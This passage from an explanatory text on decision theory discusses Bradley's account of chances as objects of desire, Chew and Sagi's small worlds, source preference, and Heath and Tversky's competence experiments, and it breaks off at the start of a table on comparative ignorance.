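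A plausible tag can also fail when someone works out its implications. In one popular defence of the Allais choices, winning nothing with B on ticket 1 brings regret because A would have paid $1 million, whereas winning nothing with D on that ticket does not. But C would also have paid $1 million on ticket 1. Baccelli and Mongin show that under a rule that measures regret by comparing two bets ticket by ticket, the regrets are the same in both pairs, so the rule cannot explain why anyone would choose A from the first pair and D from the second.

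### Chances as something to desire

Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, proposes using the bet's chance of winning as the tag, which makes the tag depend on the whole bet. A chance here is an objective feature of the world, such as the proportion of winning balls in an urn, and the agent may be unsure what it is. Bradley suggests that people value chances of a prize as well as the prize itself, and that they value an increase in the chance more when the chance is low than when it is high.

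He illustrates this with a smaller three-colour urn, which holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Suppose the agent thinks the three possible compositions equally probable, and assigns utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 to chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 of winning $100. These utilities are only an example. The table gives the chance of winning each bet under each composition, and each bet's average utility across the compositions.

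| Bet | Two black | One black, one yellow | Two yellow | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.80 |

She prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's respondents typically did. Bradley shows that, with equal probabilities for the compositions, these preferences require

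2U(1/3) > U(0) + U(2/3)

2U(2/3) > U(1/3) + U(1).

Each extra third of a chance must be worth less than the one before, much as an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person.

The sure-thing principle no longer forbids these choices. Suppose both unknown balls are yellow and someone draws one of them. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing, but the bet on red had a 1/3 chance of winning and the bet on black had none. Bradley thinks winning nothing can be worse if you never had a chance of winning. The two bets then have different outcomes in a state where they seemed to have the same one, so the principle does not apply.

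His tag also avoids the odd result about certain wins. The chance of winning a bet on "red or black" from Ellsberg's unknown urn is 1 whatever the ratio of red to black balls, so the bet is worth exactly as much as the same bet on the known urn.

Bradley gives up linearity in chances. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a chance x of a good is worth x times as much as the good itself, so a 1/3 chance of our $100 would be worth 1/3 and not 0.5. Bradley keeps Savage's expected utility for the agent's uncertainty about the composition. He says we can give up linearity, give up Savage's theory, or call the Ellsberg choices irrational.

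A person whose choices depend on the source of uncertainty does not have to reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. When only one prize is at stake, every utility function U that increases with the chance of winning it ranks lotteries with known chances in the same order, so only choices between unknown chances can reveal whether U is curved.

Bradley's outcomes still conflict with Savage's theorem, which requires, for each outcome, an act that yields it in every state. If we treat compositions as states and chances as outcomes, as in the table, we can at least imagine a bet that offers any given chance under every composition. But Bradley's full description of an outcome includes both the chance and the result, such as "won $100 when the chance was 1/3". No act can yield this outcome in every state, because an act that wins in every state has a chance of 1.

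### Why the chance might still matter afterwards

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, use a framework that does not require impossible acts. It comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who treated both belief and desire as attitudes to propositions. His theory gives no desirability to a contradiction, so the agent never has to rank winning for certain at a chance of 1/3. The desirability of any other proposition A is an average over the exclusive ways in which A could be true:

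V(A) = Σ V(Aᵢ)P(Aᵢ | A).

A claim about chances is also a proposition, so an agent can desire that it be true. Let L be the proposition that the outcomes A₁, A₂ and so on have chances α₁, α₂ and so on. Stefánsson and Bradley consider three principles:

- The Principal Principle, due to David Lewis, is that an agent who knows the chance of an outcome should believe in that outcome to the same degree: P(Aᵢ | L) = αᵢ.
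- Chance Neutrality is that once she knows which outcome occurred, its earlier chance should not matter to her: V(Aᵢ and L) = V(Aᵢ).
- Linearity is that the value of L is the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by their chances: V(L) = Σ αᵢV(Aᵢ).

They prove that the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality together imply Linearity. The proof starts from Jeffrey's formula and applies one principle at each step:

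V(L) = Σ V(Aᵢ and L)P(Aᵢ | L)

= Σ V(Aᵢ)P(Aᵢ | L), by Chance Neutrality

= Σ V(Aᵢ)αᵢ, by the Principal Principle.

Anyone who rejects Linearity must therefore reject one of the other two. Stefánsson and Bradley keep the Principal Principle and drop Chance Neutrality, because an agent who violates the Principal Principle may choose a 20% chance of a prize she wants over a 30% chance of the same prize. In a later paper, *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley derives a version of the principle from the rule that, when two acts have the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one that gives the better outcome a higher chance. Without Chance Neutrality, the agent still weights by her degrees of belief, as Jeffrey's formula requires, and Linearity fails only for chances.

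Chance Neutrality has some intuitive appeal. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) describes someone who finds a lottery ticket and hopes it belongs to the smaller of two lotteries, where it would have a better chance of winning. Once he knows the ticket has won, it seems irrational to still prefer that it came from the smaller lottery.

Stefánsson and Bradley reply with the case of Bob, whose father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. He would much rather go without the watch after a fair toss than without having had a chance at it. Following Broome, we could describe these outcomes as "no watch, treated fairly" and "no watch, treated unfairly". Stefánsson and Bradley object that this saves Chance Neutrality in name only, since being treated fairly here consists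 in having had a chance. They see their own theory as a principled form of redescription, because it openly includes chances in outcomes and doesn't encourage adding whatever we need.

Bob's case makes it plausible that having had a chance can still matter after the outcome is settled. It gives weaker support to the same claim about Ellsberg's bettor, who wants only money and has no sibling to be treated equally with.

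They also make a separate argument against Linearity, using a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich she is. If Linearity holds, her reason must be that extra dollars are worth less to her, and the eleventh dollar she would gain can be worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. The same reasoning applies each time she becomes $21 richer, so the 200th extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, as much as that tenth-to-last dollar. Because the value of extra dollars falls this fast, someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, which is absurd.

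Stefánsson and Bradley admit that few people may be so cautious at every level of wealth, but they think a rational person could be. Even if they are right, the argument does not show that chances are objects of desire, because the agent who squares her probabilities in the Allais problem isn't bound by Linearity either. However, Bradley's curved utility for chances can produce Ellsberg's choices, which her weighting function cannot.

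### Testing the account

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, argue that Bradley should tag each outcome with the chance of drawing the colour that actually came up, rather than the chance of winning. If both unknown balls are yellow and someone draws yellow, that chance is 2/3 whichever bet the agent made. The bets on red and on black then share an outcome again, as do the other two bets, so the Ellsberg choices violate the sure-thing principle. Mongin and Baccelli consider their tag more natural because it describes what happened in one state, whereas the chance of winning also depends on what the bet pays in other states.

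But what belongs in the outcome should depend on what the agent cares about. A bettor has an obvious reason to care about her chance of winning, but it's harder to see why she would care how common the winning or losing colour was. Their calculation does confirm that, for the rescue to work, the tag must depend on the whole bet.

They also complain that Bradley saves the sure-thing principle trivially, by making sure it does not apply. They are right about the principle, but his account as a whole is not trivial, because the typical choices follow from equal probabilities for the compositions and a curved U. Schwarz defends keeping the simple expected-utility rule and putting the constraints on the utility function. Mongin and Baccelli had called it "utterly unpractical" to build a theory of regret that way. Schwarz accepts that they may be right for some applications, but treats this as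 a matter of convenience.

Their objection to Jeffrey's framework seems more serious. In the representation theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for it in 1966, an agent's preferences do not determine a single probability measure. Suppose she expects either a good result, with desirability 1, or a bad one, with desirability −1, and gives each a probability of 1/2. We can change the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4 and the desirabilities to 2/3 and −2, and if we adjust every other proposition in the same way, her preferences stay the same. Bradley's explanation depends on separating her beliefs about the urn from her desire for chances, and preferences alone may not allow us to do that. James Joyce solved the problem by adding a separate ranking of propositions by likelihood, but we can then no longer infer belief from preference alone.

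If people avoid the unknown urn because they dislike missing information, they should avoid it whether they stand to win or lose $100. Bradley cites three experiments in which people avoided ambiguity over gains but sought it over losses, though he calls the evidence fairly sparse. His account can fit this reversal, since people may value chances of losses differently from chances of gains, but it predicts the reversal only with a further assumption about how people value each.

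Larry Epstein devised a harder case, in which the agent bets directly on the composition of the three-ball urn. A draw from a second urn, which also holds one red ball and two that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio, decides that composition. If the draw is red, the first urn gets one black and one yellow ball; if black, two black balls; if yellow, two yellow ones. Epstein argues that a rational agent should show the same preferences here as in Ellsberg's problem. Bradley disagrees, because the agent is now betting on what the chances are, and her choice does not affect them.

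His answer works if the composition is already fixed, since each bet then has a chance of either 1 or 0. If the draw that decides the composition hasn't happened yet, her choice does affect her chance of winning. A bet on the mixed composition has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on two black balls has an unknown chance between 0 and 2/3. An agent with Bradley's curved utility for chances should prefer the bet on the mixed composition, as Epstein expects.

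The same point limits how many source preferences the account can explain. On most theories of chance, a past event has a chance of 1 or 0. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two claims, one about the result of an old football match and the other about the date of an old opera. If she values her chance at the time she bets, each bet is worth 1/2 × U(1) + 1/2 × U(0), however curved U is. If she knows football well and would rather bet on the match, whether for or against the claim, a desire for chances does not explain her preference.

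## What a source is, and where probabilities still work

The football match and the opera are different sources of uncertainty. *Measuring natural source dependence* defines a source as a family of events generated by a similar mechanism of uncertainty. Draws from one urn form a source, and so do the closing values of one stock index or the temperatures in one city.

If someone prefers one source whichever way she has to bet, no single probability measure fits her choices, but probabilities may still describe her bets within each source. The economists Chew Soo Hong and Jacob Sagi worked out how to use choices alone to find the groups of events within which probabilities describe a person's bets.

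### Exchangeable events

Chew and Sagi (2004), in *Event Exchangeability*, start from the idea of exchangeable events, which they trace to Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Two events that cannot both occur are exchangeable if the agent is always indifferent to swapping their outcomes. Suppose two acts differ only in that one gives x on event E and x′ on event E′, while the other gives x′ on E and x on E′. If E and E′ are exchangeable, the agent is indifferent between these acts, whatever x and x′ are and whatever the acts give elsewhere.

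That last condition makes exchangeability much stricter than being equally good to bet on. Suppose an urn holds 50 red balls, numbered 1 to 50, and 50 that are blue or green in an unknown ratio, and an agent finds a bet on green as good as a bet on red balls 1 to 20. If both bets also pay $100 on blue, the first becomes a bet on "green or blue", which wins on exactly 50 balls, and the second becomes a bet on "red 1 to 20 or blue", which wins on anywhere from 20 to 70. If she dislikes unknown chances, she will prefer "green or blue". Green and the 20 red balls are therefore not exchangeable, although she liked the original bets equally.

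We can also use exchangeability to compare events that are not equally likely. If part of one event is exchangeable with a second event, we say the first contains a copy of the second, and the first seems at least as likely. If two events overlap, we compare only the parts they do not share. Chew and Sagi call two events comparable if either contains a copy of the other in this sense.

Suppose an agent finds all events in this urn comparable, and treats green as exchangeable with blue, and "green or blue" as exchangeable with red. Green must then have a copy among the red balls. If balls 1 to 20 were a copy of green, balls 21 to 40 would be a copy of blue, and balls 1 to 40 would be a copy of "green or blue". But all 50 red balls are exchangeable with "green or blue", so she would have to be indifferent to what she receives on balls 41 to 50. If she does care, 20 balls are too few, and similar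 reasoning shows that the copy must contain 25. Green, blue, red 1 to 25 and red 26 to 50 are then four exchangeable events, each with probability 1/4.

Chew and Sagi generalise this argument using three conditions:

- Of any two events that cannot both occur, one contains a copy of the other.
- If two events are exchangeable and we enlarge one by adding an event that matters to the agent, the other does not contain a copy of the enlarged event.
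- There is no endless sequence of separate events that all matter to her and in which each event is exchangeable with the next.

They prove that an agent satisfies all three exactly when a unique probability measure fits her comparisons, events with equal probability are exchangeable, and she is indifferent between acts that produce the same lottery. The measure must either allow ever finer divisions or split the world into finitely many equally probable pieces. This is a weaker form of probabilistic sophistication than Machina and Schmeidler's, because the agent's ranking of lotteries need not respect stochastic dominance.

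Without the first condition, exchangeability may not behave like equal likelihood. Chew and Sagi imagine a dart that lands in one of four regions, A, B₁, B₂ and C. The agent knows that A is larger than C if and only if B₁ is larger than B₂. She gives A and C a probability of 1/3 each and B₁ and B₂ 1/6 each. But she lowers the value of a bet that favours both A over C and B₁ over B₂, or both C over A and B₂ over B₁. If the prize has utility 1, a bet on "A or B₂" is worth 0.5 and a bet on "C or B₂" only 0.4375, so A and C are not exchangeable. Yet each of them is exchangeable with "B₁ or B₂", because the bets being compared then treat B₁ and B₂ alike.

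The method can also miss probabilities that an agent does use. The economist Simon Grant described a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to one of her two children. If p is the chance that the first child gets it, she might value the lottery at p(1 − p), which is highest at 1/2. Chances of 0.4 and 0.6 are then equally good to her, so an event with probability 0.4 is exchangeable with its complement. This breaks the second condition, although the mother relies on probabilities. Chew and Sagi reply that the problem comes from allowing only two outcomes. If the mother could also give a treat to both children or to neither, her choices would probably distinguish the two events.

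### Small worlds

Ellsberg's typical respondent violates the first of the three conditions because she does not find all events comparable. Chew and Sagi therefore look for smaller collections of events in which any two are comparable. Such a collection must include the union of all its events. If one of its events contains a copy of another, the collection must also include that copy and the rest of the larger event. A collection of this kind is a small world if it contains more than one event that matters to the agent and cannot be extended without breaking these rules.

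The term "small world" comes from Savage, who used it for the limited set of events that someone considers when making a particular decision. He intended events from different small worlds to be comparable, but Chew and Sagi (2008) allow that they may not be. Their paper, *Small worlds*, shows that under weak conditions the agent is probabilistically sophisticated within each small world, though not necessarily across them.

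In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the typical respondent is indifferent to swapping the prizes on red and black within either urn. Red and black are therefore exchangeable within each urn and, since no other colour is possible, each gets a probability of 1/2 there.

To compare red from the known urn with red from the unknown one, we set aside the state in which both balls are red. This leaves "known red, unknown black" and "known black, unknown red". A bet on red from the known urn pays $100 in the first of these states and $0 in the second, $100 if both balls are red, and $0 if both are black. Swapping the prizes in the first two states turns it into a bet on red from the unknown urn, which she likes less, so the two states are not exchangeable. Because each is a single state, neither has a smaller part that could be a copy of the other. Red from the known urn and red from the unknown urn are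 therefore not comparable, and no small world contains both.

So an even chance of $100 can be worth $45 to her from the known urn and $30 from the unknown urn. We can write her value for an act f that depends only on source s as

W(f) = V_s(p_f),

where p_f is the lottery that the probabilities for s give f. The only change from ordinary probabilistic sophistication is that V now depends on the source. Chew and Sagi suggest that we can interpret ambiguity aversion this way, as greater risk aversion in one small world than in another. Other theorists keep one utility function and give each source its own weighting curve, called a source function.

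Her choices don't show that she considers red equally likely in the two urns. She treats the two colours in each urn alike, and their probabilities must sum to 1, so each colour gets 1/2 without any comparison between urns. In *Source Theory*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) allow that such local probabilities may be the agent's beliefs or just a mathematical device for describing her choices.

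A small world need not cover every state. In the three-colour urn, if someone treats black and yellow alike, the two colours are exchangeable for her, so each has a probability of 1/2 given that the ball is not red. These probabilities describe her choices between bets that pay the same amount on red.

Two events can be comparable without belonging to a common small world. Chew and Sagi show this with a four-colour urn, and it also happens in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. There, "red or black" and "red or yellow" are comparable because they differ only in black and yellow. But a small world that contained both would also have to contain their complements, yellow and black, and therefore red. Red and black would then have to be comparable, and for Ellsberg's typical respondent they are not.

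### A test for source preference

Preferring one bet to another is not enough to show a source preference. A fan who would rather bet on her team than on a coin landing heads may expect her team to win, so we also have to ask whether she would rather bet against her team than on tails.

Tversky and Wakker (1995) use a test that does this, and Baillon and colleagues build their theory on the same condition. Let A be any event from one source and C any event from another. The agent prefers C's source if

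A ~ C implies Aᶜ ≼ Cᶜ.

Here Aᶜ is the complement of A, ~ means that she finds two bets equally good, and ≼ means that she finds the bet on the left no better than the one on the right. All the bets are for the same prize. So whenever she finds bets on A and C equally good, she finds a bet on Aᶜ no better than a bet on Cᶜ. The preference is strict if she finds the bet on Aᶜ worse for at least one such pair.

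To apply the test to Ellsberg's urns, we number the balls in the known urn from 1 to 100. Suppose the agent finds a bet on red from the unknown urn as good as a bet on balls 1 to 40, and likewise for black. The complement of "unknown red" is "unknown black", and she values a bet on that the same as a bet on any 40 numbered balls. The complement of balls 1 to 40 is balls 41 to 100, which she would rather bet on because there are 60 of them. If we find the same pattern, or at least never the reverse, for other pairs of events, she prefers the known urn.

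She finds the bet on "unknown red" exactly as good as a known 0.40 chance of the prize, so her matching probability for that event is 0.40. Her matching probability for "unknown black" is also 0.40. If she treated the urn's probabilities like known chances, her matching probabilities for an event and its complement would sum to 1, but they sum to 0.80.

As in the proof for two urns, a difference in believed likelihood cannot explain this, because if A and C have equal probabilities, so do their complements. But the argument assumes that the probabilities don't depend on which bet she chooses. If she thinks someone will fill the unknown urn after hearing which colour she has picked, she may reasonably expect to lose on either colour.

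We can also apply the test within a single source. If one probability measure describes all her bets on a source, then whenever betting on A is at least as good as betting on C, betting on the complement of A must be no better than betting on the complement of C. The typical choices in the three-colour problem fail this test, because she prefers betting on red to betting on black, but also prefers "black or yellow" (the complement of red) to "red or yellow" (the complement of black). Baillon and colleagues call a source uniform when she acts on probabilities in betting on it, so the colours are not a uniform source for her, even though they come from one urn.

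An agent can pass the test in both directions and still treat two sources differently. Suppose her matching probabilities for an event that she considers 10% likely and for its complement are 0.15 and 0.85. These sum to 1, so the test shows no preference between this source and known chances. But she values a bet on the event more than a known 10% chance, and a bet on its complement less than a known 90% chance. This is an example of insensitivity, and Baillon and colleagues give a similar one to distinguish indifference to ambiguity from neutrality towards it.

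For losses, Tversky and Wakker use the same test with a penalty in place of the prize. If the penalty is equally bad on A and on C, an agent who prefers C's source to A's finds it at least as bad on the complement of A as on the complement of C. They show that an agent whose choices over losses mirror her choices over gains avoids a source for losses if she prefers it for gains.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and familiarity

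Ambiguity aversion is the special case of source preference in which the preferred source has known probabilities. Baillon and colleagues treat risk as one source, so they don't distinguish between dice, coins and urns of known composition. Uncertainty with unknown probabilities is too varied to count as one source. For example, someone might prefer to bet on rainfall in the city where she lives rather than in the city where she was born, even though she knows neither probability.

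In an example from Chew and Sagi, people can bet on whether the 16th digit of √13 is odd or even, or make the same bet on √14. A resident of Hong Kong may prefer to bet on √13, because in Cantonese 13 sounds like "live for sure" and 14 sounds like "die for sure". A resident of the San Francisco Bay Area may prefer √14. Neither is likely to know more about one digit than about the other.

Source preference is also different from the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about something that is or will be true or false, and aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, illustrate the distinction with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan. His uncertainty about whether Osama bin Laden was there, which he called "a 55/45 situation", was epistemic.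 Even a well-planned raid could fail through bad luck, and that uncertainty was largely aleatory.

The distinction seems to affect behaviour. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues, who asked children aged four to six to catch a block that would come through either an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most children put a tray under each door if the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, but under only one if the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden. In another experiment, by Brun and Teigen, adults preferred to guess the roll of a die, the sex of a child or the result of a football match before the event rather than afterwards.

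Fox and Ulkumen attribute ambiguity aversion to a dislike of betting when one's own lack of knowledge is prominent. A future draw from the known urn involves only chance, whereas one from the unknown urn also involves ignorance of its contents. However, the distinction between chance and ignorance does not always match the distinction between sources. Once someone has drawn a ball from the known urn and hidden it, the uncertainty is epistemic, although the mechanism and the probabilities do not change. Bets before and after the draw belong to one source if we define sources by mechanism, but to two if we define them by choices and someone would always rather bet before the draw, whichever colour she has to back.

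A dislike of ignorance also doesn't explain every source preference. Tversky and Wakker report that Stanford students preferred betting on San Francisco temperatures to betting on known chances, but preferred known chances to Beijing temperatures. Familiarity is an obvious possible cause, but source preference is defined by a pattern in someone's choices, and such a pattern could also come from superstition or a dislike of unknown odds.

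### Fixing sources in advance or deriving them from choices

The easiest way to identify sources is for the modeller to choose them. Tversky and Wakker give a roulette wheel and a horse race as examples. Baillon and colleagues also mostly fix sources in advance, and compare them to commodities in consumer theory. An economist can treat tea and coffee as separate goods before knowing whether anyone prefers one to the other. Likewise, the two urns are separate sources even for an agent who is indifferent between them.

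This leaves room for arbitrary choices, such as whether rain and temperature in one city belong to the same source. It may also give an agent probabilities for events to which she assigns none. Ellsberg's acquaintances differed on this point. Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* quotes him as saying that Paul Samuelson was among those who did not violate Savage's axioms, or said they wouldn't, while Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully.

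Epstein and Zhang instead use the agent's choices to decide which events are unambiguous. Take an event T and two acts that differ only in which of two separate events outside T gets the better prize. T is unambiguous if changing the outcome that both acts give on T can never reverse her choice between them, and if the same test holds for T's complement. Otherwise, T is ambiguous. For the typical respondent to the three-colour problem, yellow is therefore ambiguous, while red and "black or yellow" are unambiguous. With some further axioms, Epstein and Zhang show that the agent is probabilistically sophisticated about acts that depend only on unambiguous events.

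These events need not form the kind of collection that probability theory usually assumes, because two events can have probabilities even if their intersection has none. Epstein and Zhang describe an urn of 100 balls in four colours, in which red and blue balls total 50, as do green and blue balls. The agent knows that "red or blue" has a chance of 1/2, and so does "green or blue". But both events occur only if the drawn ball is blue, and she does not know the chance of that.

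Epstein and Zhang assume that if two separate events are unambiguous, so is their union. Kopylov shows that their definition guarantees this only with additional assumptions, and he derives probabilities on a looser collection of events, which he calls a mosaic. If events in a mosaic divide up the whole world, the mosaic must also include the union of any two of them. His theorems apply whether the modeller lists the events in advance or derives them from choices, and they place no restrictions on how the agent chooses among ambiguous acts.

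Chew and Sagi's definition can yield many small worlds, so it fits the idea of several sources better than Epstein and Zhang's, which sorts events into only two classes. But we cannot tell from exchangeability alone which source has known probabilities, because the typical respondent treats red and black alike within each of Ellsberg's urns. Chew and Sagi acknowledge this and say that an observer would also need to know how the respondent feels about betting on known rather than unknown probabilities.

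### Bets that depend on two sources

Suppose a bet pays $100 if the balls drawn from Ellsberg's two urns have the same colour. The typical respondent's local probabilities are 1/2 for each colour in each urn, but these do not determine the probability of a match. If both balls are red with probability p, both are also black with probability p, so the chance of a match is 2p. This could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how she thinks the draws are related. Qiu and Ahn (2021), in *Uncertainty from the small to the large*, study a similar problem, in which an observer sees someone's choices in two small worlds but never sees a bet that depends on both.

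If the draws are independent and a share r of the unknown urn's balls are red, the chance of a match is ½r + ½(1 − r) = ½, whatever r is. But this doesn't determine what the bet is worth to an agent who values an even chance of $100 at $45 from the known urn and $30 from the unknown one.

Chew and Sagi say that acts which mix small worlds need more structure. They suggest we might replace the part of an act that depends on one small world with the sum of money the agent finds equally good, whatever the act pays elsewhere. Under this method, the value of the bet on a match depends on which urn we consider first. If the agent first learns the colour of the ball from the unknown urn, she has an even bet on the known urn, worth $45 whichever colour came up. If she first learns the colour from the known urn, she has an even bet on the unknown urn, worth $30. Her local probabilities are the same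 in both cases, so they don't determine whether the bet is worth $45, $30 or some other amount.

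## Which sources people prefer to bet on

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, pointed out that most experiments had used urns and similar devices, or had simply given people an estimate of the probability. They proposed that if someone considers two events equally likely, she would rather bet on the one from the subject she knows more about. They called this the competence hypothesis. If people instead dislike unknown probabilities in general, they should be as reluctant to bet on a football game as on Ellsberg's unknown urn, because no one knows the exact probability in either case.

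An older experiment by William Howell had a similar result. To win, players had to hit a target with a dart and get a lucky spin of a roulette wheel. Howell made one task easier and the other harder while keeping the overall chance of winning the same. The players knew the odds on the wheel but not their hit rate, yet 87% of their choices favoured skill over chance.

### Betting on one's own answers

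To test their hypothesis, Heath and Tversky needed to measure how likely people thought an event was without relying on their bets. Savage's method infers beliefs from bets, so people who simply preferred to bet on a familiar subject would wrongly appear to think that events in that subject were more likely.

They therefore asked about beliefs first. Fifty-five students answered 30 general knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. The students then chose between a bet that paid if their answer was right and a bet that paid if they drew a winning chip from a bag of 100. The number of winning chips matched their confidence, so a student who was 75% sure could bet either on her answer or on drawing one of 75 winning chips. Twenty-six of the students played ten of their chosen bets for $1.50 each, and the other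 29 took part for course credit.

A student who cares only about likelihood should be indifferent between these bets, so students overall should bet on their own answers about half the time, however confident they are. Students who dislike unknown probabilities should prefer the chips at every confidence level. The table shows how often students bet on their answers.

| Stated confidence | Paid students | Unpaid students |
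|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% or more | 55% | 69% |

Students mostly preferred the chips when they were guessing and their own answers when they felt sure. In a repeat of the experiment, students bet on their own answers in 70% of choices on high-confidence questions, even when the chips offered a chance of winning six percentage points higher than their stated confidence. The paid students were overconfident, since they were 60% confident on average but right only 47% of the time.

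The matching separates belief from preference only if people act on the confidence they report. A student who says 75% but feels 85% sure will prefer to bet on her answer for that reason alone. Heath and Tversky checked for this on half of the questions by letting students bet against their answer or on the chips. A student who was 65% sure of answer A, for example, could bet that B, C or D was right, or bet on 35 of the chips. If she had understated her confidence, she should prefer the chips. Students preferred to bet against their answer only 40.5% of the time, however confident they had been.

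When students were confident, they tended to prefer their own judgment if they were betting on their answer, but the chips if they were betting against it. Because this preference depends on which way they had to bet, it is not a source preference as Tversky and Wakker define it. Heath and Tversky suggest that people like to back their own beliefs, or that they dislike betting on several answers at once, but students who understated their confidence would show much the same pattern. When students were guessing, they seem to have preferred the chips whichever way they bet, which fits a source preference for chance over guesswork.

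### Knowledge and confidence

People tend to be confident about the subjects they know well, so we cannot tell from the quiz whether confidence or knowledge matters. At the 1988 Republican convention, Heath and Tversky asked 100 volunteers to estimate George Bush's chance of winning each of 13 states and to rate their own knowledge of each state. At every level of probability, the volunteers were more willing to bet on their predictions instead of a matched lottery when they knew the state better. For their home states, 70% preferred to bet on their predictions.

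Knowledge also matters when people expect to be wrong. Another 108 students answered open questions about the future, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. When they gave their prediction less than an even chance of being right, they preferred betting on it to betting on a matched lottery in 61% of cases if they rated their knowledge of the subject as high, compared with 36% if they rated it as low.

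Heath and Tversky then recruited 12 students who knew about politics but not football, and 11 who knew about football but not politics. Each student ranked sets of three bets with the same stated probability of winning: a prediction in their strong subject, a prediction in their weak subject, and a lottery. On a scale where 1 is best and 3 is worst, the average ranks were 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weak subject. Choosing the strong subject over the lottery would have lowered the students' chance of winning, because they were most overconfident about the subject they knew best. Bets on the strong subject would have won 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the lotteries.

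These experiments all rely on the probabilities people stated. In their last experiment, Heath and Tversky instead asked 68 students only to price bets that each paid $15 if a claim was true. No student priced both a claim and its opposite. The table gives the median prices for claims about how many undergraduates live in university housing at Stanford, where the students were studying, and at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

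| | Bet on the claim | Bet on its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| More than 85% at Stanford | $7.50 | $10 |
| More than 70% at Las Vegas | $3 | $7 |

The students paid more for both Stanford bets, so the difference cannot be explained by a belief that one claim was more likely than the other. Heath and Tversky tested 12 such pairs of familiar and unfamiliar claims. The median prices of both bets were higher for the familiar subject in five pairs, and for the unfamiliar subject in none. This is better evidence of source preference than the quiz, although it compares groups of students rather than one person's choices.

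On average, the students paid $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects, $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, and $7 for a coin toss with the same prize. So in this experiment, they avoided unfamiliar subjects more than they sought out familiar ones.

Some people seek out unknown probabilities in a subject they know. In *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, Tversky and Fox (1995) studied basketball fans who, according to Baillon and colleagues, were averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's urns but sought it in basketball games. A single measure of how much such a fan dislikes ambiguity therefore can't describe her preferences.

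Financial markets offer looser evidence. Investors tend to hold too few foreign shares (home bias), and Baillon and colleagues note that treating domestic and foreign shares as different sources can account for this. Heath and Tversky suggest that familiarity might also explain why some investors put their money into a few companies instead of spreading it. But an investor may expect the companies she knows to do better, and we can't tell from her portfolio whether she would also rather bet against them than against unfamiliar ones.

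### Credit, blame and missing knowledge

Heath and Tversky think people care about credit and blame as well as money. Someone who knows football can take credit for a correct prediction and dismiss a wrong one as an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football can't take much credit for a lucky guess, and her ignorance is to blame if she loses. With a lottery, winning and losing are both just luck. The balance of credit and blame is therefore best for familiar subjects, worse for lotteries and worst for unfamiliar subjects, which matches how the football and politics experts ranked their bets.

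This explanation adds something to the outcome, much like the tags on prizes discussed earlier. It also fits Ellsberg's urns, because the bettor could in principle know the ratio of balls in the unknown urn but doesn't.

The same idea predicts that people will prefer to bet on the future rather than the past. Heath and Tversky offered 184 people $5 if they could guess whether a randomly chosen share would rise or fall the next day, or whether it had risen or fallen the day before. Participants couldn't look up the answer, but 67% preferred to guess the next day's movement. Neither probability was known, so ambiguity aversion doesn't explain this preference. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose that people dislike betting when they feel relatively ignorant only to the extent that they see the uncertainty as knowable.

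*Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* proposes another explanation, which doesn't involve credit or blame. A bet draws a person's attention to a question she can't answer. She avoids the bet if she finds the question unpleasant to think about, but may seek it out if she enjoys thinking about the question. A basketball fan may therefore prefer to bet on the next game than on the contents of an urn, because she presumably enjoys thinking about the game more.

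Competence does not seem to replace ambiguity aversion entirely. Moore and colleagues (2010) object that most tests of the competence hypothesis also vary how much control people have and where the ambiguity comes from. They separated these factors in three experiments and found independent effects of competence and ambiguity aversion. In one experiment, people preferred a known probability to an ambiguous bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubts about their ability.

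### Seeing one urn or both

If people avoid the unknown urn because it makes them feel ignorant, they may feel less ignorant when they have nothing to compare it with. Fox and Tversky (1995) argue in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* that people are averse to ambiguity because they compare an uncertain event with a less ambiguous one, or themselves with someone more knowledgeable. They call this the comparative ignorance hypothesis.

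They tested it by asking 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a bet with a $100 prize, using bags of poker chips in place of Ellsberg's urns. Some students priced only the known bag, some only the unknown bag, and some both. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005) report the average prices in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, along with their own experiment, which they ran in two versions with 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University and a $55 prize. The table gives the price each group put on the first bag it saw.

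| Experiment | Bags seen | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|---|
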